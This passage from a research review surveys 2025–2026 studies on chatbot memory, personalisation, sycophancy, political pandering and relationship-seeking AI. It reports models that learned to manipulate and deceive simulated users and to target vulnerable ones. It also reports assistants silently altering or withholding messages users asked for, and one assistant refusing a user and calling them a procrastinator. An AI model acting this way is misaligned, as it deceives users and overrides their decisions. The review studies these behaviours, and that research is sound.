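Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people took part in a fictional scenario where an assistant argued against expert recommendations. The researchers varied how warm the assistant was and how closely it tailored its arguments. The cues that changed persuasion had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the assistant. All of this research is recent. In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified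 only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

These experiments mostly test a single message or conversation, so they could miss an effect that builds up. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, found tentative evidence of one. They asked 90 people to rate messages encouraging them to exercise, some of which a model had adapted to the person's personality. Individually, the adapted messages scored no better than the others. But people who received a higher proportion of them rated the messages overall as more personalised and appropriate. The proportion depended partly on when the model judged a message suitable, so differences between people or their circumstances could explain the result. Participants also rated the messages for situations they recalled from the past week, rather than receiving them in those situations.

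### The five-day trial of personalised advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire about their life, personality and values. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three arms. In the control arm, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. In the memory arm, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, updated every day. In the survey arm, it received a summary of the person's questionnaire answers, which stayed the same.

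About 10% of participants who finished the first session later dropped out, at similar rates in each arm. People noticed the personalisation: on a seven-point scale, participants in the memory arm rated the chatbot as 0.80 points more personalised than the control group did, and those in the survey arm rated it 0.94 points higher.

Participants rated their closeness to the AI by choosing one of seven pictures that showed the two progressively closer together. In the control arm, closeness rose by an estimated 0.15 of a step per session, or about 0.6 over the trial. Average closeness barely differed between the arms, at 4.16 in the control arm, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. The table gives the estimated daily changes, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the control arm.

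| Outcome | Rise per session in the control arm | Extra rise with memory | Extra rise with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness (seven steps) | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Self-reported depth of the conversation (1–7) | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Usefulness (1–5) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Counted disclosures | 0.16 | 0.10* | not reported |
| Willingness to act on the advice (1–7) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05* |

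After the last session, the researchers tested overreliance by asking participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, ten of them impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Participants believed that impossible answers could cost them a bonus. Those in the personalised arms accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those in the control arm. But the assistant gave everyone the same list, so the task measured whether trust carried over from the earlier conversations. It did not test whether people accept bad advice more readily when it is tailored to them.

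### Where the arms differed

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to count the separate pieces of personal information in people's messages. The count rose about 60% faster in the memory arm than in the control arm, with most of the difference in opinions and personal experiences. Yet people in the memory arm did not describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate, so they may have told the chatbot more without realising it. This matters for the rival view because each disclosure gives a memory system more to store. If the system draws out more disclosures as it learns, that would complete one turn of a feedback loop.

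After the first session, people were less willing to act on advice from the personalised chatbots than from the control, by 0.34 points in the memory arm and 0.39 points in the survey arm. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon can feel intrusive, although the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. They acknowledge that the difference may be explained by the instructions on how to personalise, which only the personalised chatbots had. By the fifth day, the gap had roughly halved in the survey arm.

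By the end of the trial, people in the control and memory arms were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than at the start. In the survey arm, comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. The difference from the control arm was statistically significant for experts and narrowly missed significance for friends. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems like a machine, while one that recalls earlier conversations seems more like a person and so replaces human advisers more easily.

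The researchers conclude that the form of personalisation matters, since memory and survey data had effects of different sizes and sometimes in different directions. This is a narrower claim than "personalisation makes little difference". The evidence for the exceptions is uneven. The researchers planned the analysis of comfort with advisers in advance and corrected it for multiple comparisons, but they changed the statistical model. The analyses of counted disclosures and willingness to act on advice were exploratory, so some of those results may be due to chance.

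### What five days can establish

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes common to all three arms to repeated exposure. But they randomised personalisation and gave everyone the same exposure. Without an arm that used no AI, they can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of thinking about relationships every day for five days. The topics could also have contributed, since the first on the researchers' list asks people to describe an ideal relationship, while the fourth asks about a time when someone hurt them, which invites more personal answers from anyone. Five days of thinking about painful relationships might also make people warier of asking friends for advice.

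All three arms used the same underlying model, so the trial can't show whether a warmer or more sycophantic one would have made people feel closer. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models, but their participants did not return day after day. Neither study directly tests the claim that shared behaviour outweighs personalisation over repeated use.

The trial gives better evidence that these two forms of personalisation had little effect on average closeness, but its results are compatible with a fairly wide range of effects. Closeness grew by 0.03 of a step more per session with memory than without it (standard error 0.03), with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.09. At the top of that range, closeness would grow 60% faster with memory. Akbulut and colleagues had aimed for 380 people per arm, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (*d* = 0.30),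 but the final sample averaged about 330 per arm. A smaller effect could easily have gone undetected, and it could become important if it kept building over months of use.

The memory chatbot also had limited information. Even on the last day, it held only a summary of four short conversations, while a real assistant may hold years of them. The researchers told the personalised chatbots to use only what people had stated, without inferring more. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI offers some reassurance, since memory had no detectable effect on social and emotional health in that trial.

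The personalised chatbots had different instructions from the control chatbot, which complicates every comparison with the control arm. In the published prompts, for example, only the personalised chatbots are told to match the user's tone and emotional intensity. That could have hidden an effect of personal information or made one appear where there was none. The memory and survey chatbots shared these general instructions, so a direct comparison between them is less affected by this problem.

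Differences between participants were also much larger than differences between arms. The estimated standard deviation of the change in closeness was about 0.35 of a step per session, more than twice the average change. If individual rates follow a bell curve, about a third of participants grew less close to the chatbot, while about one in six moved at least half a step closer per session. The average therefore reveals little about any one participant. A small average difference between arms is compatible with personalisation having a large effect on a few people, although this spread doesn't show that it did.

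### Closeness, attachment and addiction

A rise of 0.6 on a seven-point scale is also far from attachment in the psychological sense. *Human-AI attachment* defines an attachment figure as someone a person turns to for comfort when upset, relies on as a secure base from which to explore, and feels distress at being separated from. Some researchers argue that studies of AI should apply this definition strictly. Akbulut and colleagues measured closeness, which can grow without any of these signs.

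Research on dependence faces similar problems of definition. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 37 studies of problematic AI use that met its criteria in a July 2025 search. Some treat dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others distinguish them. One was meant to examine reliance but actually examined emotional bonding. Most were one-time surveys, and more than half sampled university students.

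Such surveys consistently link compulsive use with loneliness and depression, but they can't show which came first. Loneliness may lead to heavy chatbot use or result from it. Dagnino and colleagues call for experiments and studies that follow people over time. Surveys can also oversample people with strong attachments to chatbots. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey that linked the quality of people's relationships with Replika to signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Its 123 participants came from social media groups for users of companion chatbots, where devoted users are probably overrepresented.

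Some users' reactions do resemble withdrawal. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* says the pattern resembles behavioural addiction but may not be clinically diagnosable. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. Shen (2026) acknowledges that critics see too little evidence of impaired functioning, but warns that too much caution could leave real problems undiagnosed.

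Because of these weaknesses, the surveys can't show that either a personalised bond or frequent use of any chatbot causes dependence.

### The case for personalisation

Defenders of personalisation say that an assistant serves people better when it knows their goals and circumstances. Akbulut and colleagues list claimed benefits such as adapting lessons to a student, making technology more accessible and keeping up as someone's preferences change. A personalised system could also respond to people with different values without holding them all to one standard.

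Research outside product memory gives this case some support. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an analysis of 57 studies in which tailored printed health materials were better at changing people's behaviour. It also cites personalised conversations with AI that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. However, that figure doesn't separate the effect of the tailoring from that of the rest of the conversation. This ability to change minds could be beneficial or dangerous, depending on what the system argues for.

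The benefits also depend on how a model is personalised. Kirk and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, found that users preferred models trained further on their own preferences to both models without personalisation and models that only received information about the user in the prompt. The chatbots in the five-day trial used the prompt method.

That trial offers little support for the claimed benefits. Participants rated the personalised chatbots as no more competent, useful, appropriate or friendly than the control. Relationship advice may be a poor test, because people explain their situation as they talk. Memory should help more with a question like the diver's, where the right answer depends on equipment the user might not think to mention. Akbulut and colleagues measured how personalised the chatbots felt but did not report how much the advice differed between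 groups.

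## Whether a user's history changes what the AI says

Researchers can test whether a user's history changes the advice itself, and not just how personal it feels, by asking a model the same question with and without that history. In the notation used earlier, they keep *x* fixed, change *z* and compare the answers. If each user and AI form a distinct loop, the answers should change in ways that depend on the person. If shared behaviour matters more, most of what the model does should stay the same whoever is asking.

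### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) ran this test with real histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and looked for agreement sycophancy, which is excessive approval of the user, and perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint and can happen without open agreement.

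To measure agreement, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only stories whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They rewrote each story as a question any student might ask, ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o labelled a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. Its labels matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

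The table shows how often each model gave a sycophantic reply when it had no context, and the estimated change in percentage points when it had either the student's conversation or a memory profile. To make the profile, a language model condensed the conversation into a set of notes about the student.

| Model | No context | Change with the conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
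| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had a larger effect than the information in the profile. The same problem complicates the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues.

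The researchers also gave the models machine-written conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In the first two, this was close to the effect of real conversations. Neither how well a model understood a student's personality nor the student's gender or politics significantly predicted how much the model approved of them. Agreement therefore depended more on whether the model had extra text, and in what form, than on who the user was. Two people with memory switched on might both get more approval than someone without it, but be treated much the same as each other.

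Perspective sycophancy depended more on the person. Participants read pairs of short policy explanations, one written with their conversation as context and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their political views. On average, context made no significant difference in either model tested, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini, but it did make a difference when the model could work out the participant's politics. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when participants rated the model's guess about their views as very accurate than when the model made no guess.

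Participants gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the prompt asked for any one policy on a topic such as taxes or immigration, and even two answers generated from the same prompt and context could easily describe different policies. Comparing two answers written without context would have shown how much of the 48% was chance.

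### What a memory leaves out

A short memory of a conversation can mislead a model more than the full conversation does, because of what the memory system leaves out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recalling Too Well* with a benchmark called Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests (MIST). The benchmark uses science and medical questions with known answers, and moral dilemmas on which people broadly agree. For each one, a language model generates a plausible misconception, or a questionable moral rule, that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two copies of a model then act out a chat in which a user expresses this belief to an assistant. Finally, the model being tested gets the original question with either the full chat or the memories that a commercial memory system extracted from it.

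The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the answer the user's belief favoured. On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full chat, 18.1% with memories from the memory system Zep, 34.3% with memories from MemOS and 41.2% with memories from Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the full chat and 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on the science questions, where GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time with the full chat and no more than 3.7% with any of the memory systems.

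Suppose a user tells an assistant that reading a partner's messages is fine if you suspect an affair, and the assistant explains why it isn't. A system that stores brief facts about the user may keep only a note that this person thinks checking a partner's phone is justified. When a related question comes up in a later chat, the model receives the user's belief without the assistant's objection.

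Variations on the test support this explanation. Mem0 kept an average of only 1.3 memories per moral dilemma, or about 47 tokens. Its rate hardly changed when the simulated assistant criticised the user's belief instead of supporting it (42.1% and 43.7%). Zep appears to retain more of the assistant's side of the conversation, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with the same change. When the user accepted the criticism and retracted the belief, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

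Brevity alone doesn't explain the effect. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's snippets with similarly compressed prose summaries written to cover both speakers. Sycophancy on moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate test of factual recall rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. The instructions around the text also mattered. Sycophancy was 21.4% when a prompt presented the full chat as memories, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt. This fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion that telling a model to use information about someone makes it more agreeable.

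The same mechanism can improve answers, because the models followed users' correct beliefs as well as their incorrect ones. When the user's belief was correct, including it in the chat or the memory corrected 72–87% of the models' wrong moral answers.

The users in MIST are artificial, and in the main tests they express a mistaken belief and don't retract it. The three memory systems are services sold to developers, so the figures don't apply directly to memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Anthropic's move in July 2026 from one summary to separate entries might be a step in the wrong direction, depending on whether an entry keeps Claude's objection along with the user's claim.

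### Political answers that follow the user

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok present different political realities to different people. They used a DeepSeek model to play five American political types, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone. These artificial users argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The researchers repeated each combination 100 times to separate real differences from random variation in wording.

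The researchers measured divergence in several ways. The simulated user ended each chat with a codeword showing whether it judged that it had persuaded the chatbot or that it never would. Software scored how similar the two sides' messages were in meaning. The researchers also asked the chatbot for news sources and, after the discussion, asked it the same set of factual questions, such as how confident we can be, from 0 to 100, that the 2020 elections were secure.

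The chatbots converged on the user's starting view in 60–90% of conversations, according to *AI Pandering*. The outlets they recommended also varied with the user's ideology. Grok gave the most liberal of the five user types 60% of its recommendations for left-wing outlets, and the most conservative type 52% of its recommendations for right-wing outlets. Each type would have received about 20% of the recommendations for each kind of outlet if Grok had ignored ideology.

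The factual answers varied less, and only on some subjects. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" more than 85% of the time to centrist and liberal users, but only about 60–70% of the time to the most conservative users. With those users, it more often acknowledged "concerns" before adding that investigators had found no evidence. It almost always rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good, whoever was asking. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that a chatbot adapts its answer to the user when the question leaves room to hedge.

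The divergence appeared quickly. Most of the convergence came from the most conservative users, whose messages started furthest from the chatbot's and soon moved closer. Each extra turn raised the similarity score by only 0.0016, when average scores mostly lay between 0.65 and 0.80. Each topic the pair had already discussed raised it by another 0.0055. Because the researchers randomised the order of topics, this suggests that a little of the adaptation carried over from one subject to the next. But this is the effect of earlier exchanges between the same pair, so it doesn't establish what a product's memory feature would carry into a new chat months later.

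Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because their simulated users argue more clearly and consistently than most people. The simulated user also judged whether it had won the argument, so the 60–90% figure, unlike the results on factual questions, depends partly on how readily DeepSeek's model classifies a reply as agreement.

*Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports on a comparison of many more models by researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil. They tested 21 models, first with no information about the user, then with the user described as left-wing or right-wing. All 21 shifted towards the user's stated politics. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shifted least, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano shifted most, and model size alone did not explain the differences. Answers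 diverged more on the economy and public safety than on corruption and democratic institutions. The study measures how models respond when they are told the user's politics. A real assistant would first have to infer those politics from past chats or find them in memory, and Anthropic, for example, leaves politics out of Claude's memory unless the user includes it.

### When history outweighs the latest instruction

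History can also make an assistant less compliant. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant lets its accumulated picture of the user override the user's current request without permission. This differs from sycophancy, in which the model gives too much weight to the user's present view rather than an earlier one.

Yang began by collecting 118 public accounts of AI use, some of which fit this description. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier requests, noted that several had also been called "final", told the user they were procrastinating and declined to help. Such accounts show the kind of behaviour people notice, but not how often it occurs.

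A controlled experiment then had six models each spend ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. In some runs, the executive defended the decision, sometimes with doubts, and then abruptly asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to regret the decision and then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. In another scenario, a founder spent ten turns planning to take a company public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email to tell the board about the decision. Some models wrote that the plan was only on hold.

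| Model | Wrote the message about Alex (of 45 runs) | Of those, changed it without being asked | Board email: as asked / altered / withheld (of 15 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

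The conversation clearly made the difference in Alex's case. When Yang opened a new chat with the same requests, the five models tested wrote the message all 130 times. With the conversation included, Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider when it withheld the message. Kimi wrote the message in more than half of its runs and usually refused outright in the rest. DeepSeek almost always wrote it but often added apologies or self-blame that nobody had requested.

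The history these models stuck to included their own earlier replies. Similarly, the chatbots in Mehta and colleagues' records kept endorsing delusions they had already endorsed. A user who wants to change direction may therefore find that the assistant sticks to its own past advice as well as to what the user said earlier.

Yang's third study tested what people would do with a message altered by a scripted assistant. The 360 participants backed a fictional startup, then withdrew and asked for a cancellation letter. In one group of 60, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five sent it, and 11 of them later said they had wanted to cancel. People in this group were no more likely than those who got the right letter to feel that the assistant had tried to change their minds.

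It can be reasonable for an assistant to question a sudden reversal. The executive gave no reason for the change, and a good human adviser might well have asked for one. Altering the letter without telling the user is much harder to defend. Yang's evidence comes from history within a single conversation, and whether stored memories would produce the same behaviour in a new chat remains untested.

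### Companions that drift without adapting

The idea of a loop between one person and one AI depends on the system using that person's history fairly consistently. Research on AI companions gives reason to doubt that it does.

*RealCompanion* (2026) draws on records of ten real relationships between people and an AI companion. Only 3.4% of the sampled messages needed information from outside the current thread, and the relevant passage was then a median of 2,157 messages back. Supplying that passage made the replies considerably better, but none of the systems tested could identify when to look for it. Three other systems tried to reconstruct a description of the person from the records. For every hundred details they recovered, they invented about seventy to eighty more, so a companion using such a description would be adapting partly to false information about the user.

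An AI can also lose its persona for reasons unrelated to the user. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, a 2026 study of persistent AI agents, removing the standing instruction that gave an agent its persona led to at least one sign of failure in 37 of 40 sessions, while there were no failures in the 20 sessions that kept the instruction. Increasing the number of repeated exchanges from 1 to 15 did not raise the risk. A user whose AI companion suddenly seemed like a stranger might blame something they had written when the cause was a missing instruction.

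A system can lack user invariance even if the differences in its answers have nothing to do with what each user is like. For example, unrelated text made Gemini and Llama more approving. Two people's companions could therefore diverge without either one adapting to its user. Such divergence can still upset or mislead someone, and it is a reason to test systems after long use, but it gives much less support to the idea that each companion is steadily learning what works on its user.

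### The slower route through everyone's ratings

Users also change AI systems collectively, through training. When a company trains a model on people's ratings, answers that many users like become more common for everyone, including people who never rated anything. This is also a feedback loop, between a whole population and a shared model. La Banca reports that the Campinas researchers suspect that such training contributed to the political mirroring they observed.

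Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested an extreme version of this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Extra safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

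This result makes it harder to choose between the two main views. Shared training produced a model that treated people differently depending on what they revealed in conversation, even though it had no stored memory of them. A company that tested the model on typical users could easily miss the problem. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers optimised for user approval much more directly than a company normally would.

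A milder form of the problem affected real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a new training signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

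The sycophancy episode is good evidence that behaviour shared across all users matters, since one update changed the answers a vast number of people received within days. OpenAI added that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

OpenAI has since made sycophancy part of its testing before release. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores to discourage it. On OpenAI's own test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. In Jain and colleagues' independent study, GPT 5.1 was the only model that did not become significantly more approving with either kind of user context, which is consistent with some improvement. But GPT-5.2 still deferred to users' mistaken moral beliefs in MIST, so reducing flattery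 in general has not stopped a one-sided memory from influencing models' answers.

### Size, persistence and differences between models

The largest effects come from tests designed to provoke them, with users who hold firm misconceptions or argue like activists. Bisbee and colleagues also looked for mirroring in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older ChatGPT models. They scored the political vocabulary of both the user and the chatbot from −1 for terms liberals favour, such as "undocumented worker", to +1 for terms conservatives favour, such as "illegal immigrant". Across 7,674 conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's.

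The link was stronger, at 0.42, in comparisons of different conversations by the same user. Many of these users switched between liberal and conservative language from one chat to the next, and the chatbot's language tended to switch too. It was responding more to the wording of the current chat than to a fixed impression of the user. Some of this matching is the ordinary courtesy of using the other person's terms, which the study can't separate from pandering.

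A difference in how a model treats the user can last through a conversation. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured whether a model encourages the user to turn to other people or presents itself as the user's only support. Chen set up contrasting stances early in a conversation, then continued both versions with identical, neutral messages. The two versions stayed about 60 points apart on Chen's scale after the prompt that caused the difference was gone, but the stance did not deepen as the conversation went on. Chen's automated judges also became unreliable in the middle of the scale, where less extreme and probably more common cases would fall.

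An early difference that persists without growing differs from the runaway divergence that Pacchiardi and colleagues worry about. The political conversations fit the same pattern, drifting slowly after the first few turns. But these experiments cover single conversations or short sequences, and even the real histories that Jain and colleagues collected span only two weeks. None of them follows a live account while its memory grows over months, so they can't rule out a slower change.

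No model was consistently the most or least affected by history. Claude Sonnet 4 became much more approving with a memory profile, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, was the model most likely to resist a user who changed course. GPT 5.1 looked steady in the advice test and GPT-5.5 wrote every message about Alex, but GPT-5.4 altered the founder's decision in 13 of 15 board emails. The studies tested different versions, and none tested the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT now uses. A good result on one measure is therefore weak evidence about how a model will do on another, and even weaker evidence about the model a person will use next year.

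## Whether sustained use changes the user

An assistant that treats everyone alike could still change the people who use it every day. To test this, researchers have to give people different chatbots, or none, and keep measuring those people for weeks. Four trials published in 2025 and 2026 did so for three or four weeks each.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study, of 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 joined a four-week trial, talking to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers wanted to know how the strength of a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour affects users, so they needed a way to set that strength precisely.

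### How a steering vector sets the dose

Experimenters usually change a chatbot's manner by writing instructions into its prompt, but a participant can undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. It processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

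*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's ordinary activations at layer 31, *v* is the steering vector, and λ is the dose. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is warmest and most sociable at λ = 1, and is cold and formal at λ = −1.

To find *v*, the team used almost 16,000 training examples, each with two replies to the same message. In one reply the chatbot sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or confiding something about its supposed life, and in the other it avoided one. The team trained *v*, without changing the model's weights, until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the other replies more likely.

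The steering was hard for users to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot partway through a conversation to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that were only prompted. In a separate study, 297 people perceived more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

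However, the vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Some of the effects on participants may therefore come from the model agreeing with them more.

### Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five doses, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on 100-point scales.

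Over the month, people found the chatbots with positive doses 7.40 points more engaging and 5.44 points more likeable than those with negative doses, but not more helpful. Average appeal rose with the dose to a peak at λ = 0.5, then fell at the full dose, perhaps because the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could lie somewhat above or below 0.5.

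The models people already use may be close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28. Another language model produced the scores by rating single replies to 100 test prompts, so the estimate is a rough guide to how those products behave over a month.

People's preference for warm chatbots shrank with use. In the first session, they rated the warm, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the cold chatbots' rise. A company that trains its models on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people want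 warmth in the long run.

Attachment showed a different pattern. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished for the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots than with relationship-avoiding ones. It also rose by 1.92 points a week across the whole trial, and somewhat faster at higher doses. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it looks more like a reaction to the approaching end than a steadily deepening bond.

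Users rated relationship-seeking chatbots 10.34 points higher than the others on a measure that combined connection, understanding and awareness of the user's feelings. But ratings fell by 1.70 points a week overall, and faster at higher doses.

None of this produced a measurable benefit to psychosocial health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores, emotional health and social health. Relationship-seeking had an estimated effect of zero standard deviations on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals are good evidence that a month with a warm chatbot does about as much for the average person's psychosocial health as a month with a cold one. Warm chatbots did improve people's mood by 2.53 points straight after a conversation, but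 this benefit faded too.

The evidence is less certain on whether either kind of chatbot is better than none, because the researchers could compare the four-week participants only with people who had a single session, and they did not assign people to the two trials at random. In that comparison, a month of emotional conversations was associated with no detectable difference in emotional health, while a month of political ones was associated with a small improvement of 0.09 standard deviations. Within the four-week trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Talking about one's troubles every day may take up time that would be better used for something else.

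### What memory added

Half of the participants in the four-week trial had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, these participants rated it 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the group without memory. But the chatbot's manner affected how people saw it much more than its memory did.

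| Outcome (100-point scales) | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Memory compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | not significant |
| Likeable | +5.44 | not significant |
| Helpful | not significant | not significant |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +2.98 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +4.53 |

Memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a relationship-seeking one rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding one, so a warm manner could be mistaken for memory. Of these trials, this one gives the most direct evidence on the dispute between the two main views, because the researchers randomised both shared behaviour and memory in the same people over the same month. The evidence favours the view that shared behaviour matters more.

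The comparison still depends on the strength of each treatment. The researchers tested extremes of manner, while the memory held at most a month of short chats. A product with years of someone's conversations, email and photos might have a larger effect. The cold chatbots were also much colder than a typical assistant, so the difference in manner was greater than most people would meet when switching products.

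### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may feel compelled to play long after the games have stopped being fun. The researchers treat engagement and likeability in the trial as signs of liking, and separation distress as a sign of wanting. They argue that with relationship-seeking AI, liking declined while wanting grew.

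They also looked for this pattern in individuals, by estimating whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month:

- 45.2% came to like the chatbot more and want it more.
- 18.1% declined on both.
- 13.8% liked it more without wanting it more.
- 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency.

Relationship-seeking chatbots made the last pattern somewhat more common than relationship-avoiding ones did, with about one more person showing it for every 23 users. The difference grew to one more person for every 11 users between relationship-seeking chatbots that discussed emotional matters and relationship-avoiding chatbots that discussed policy.

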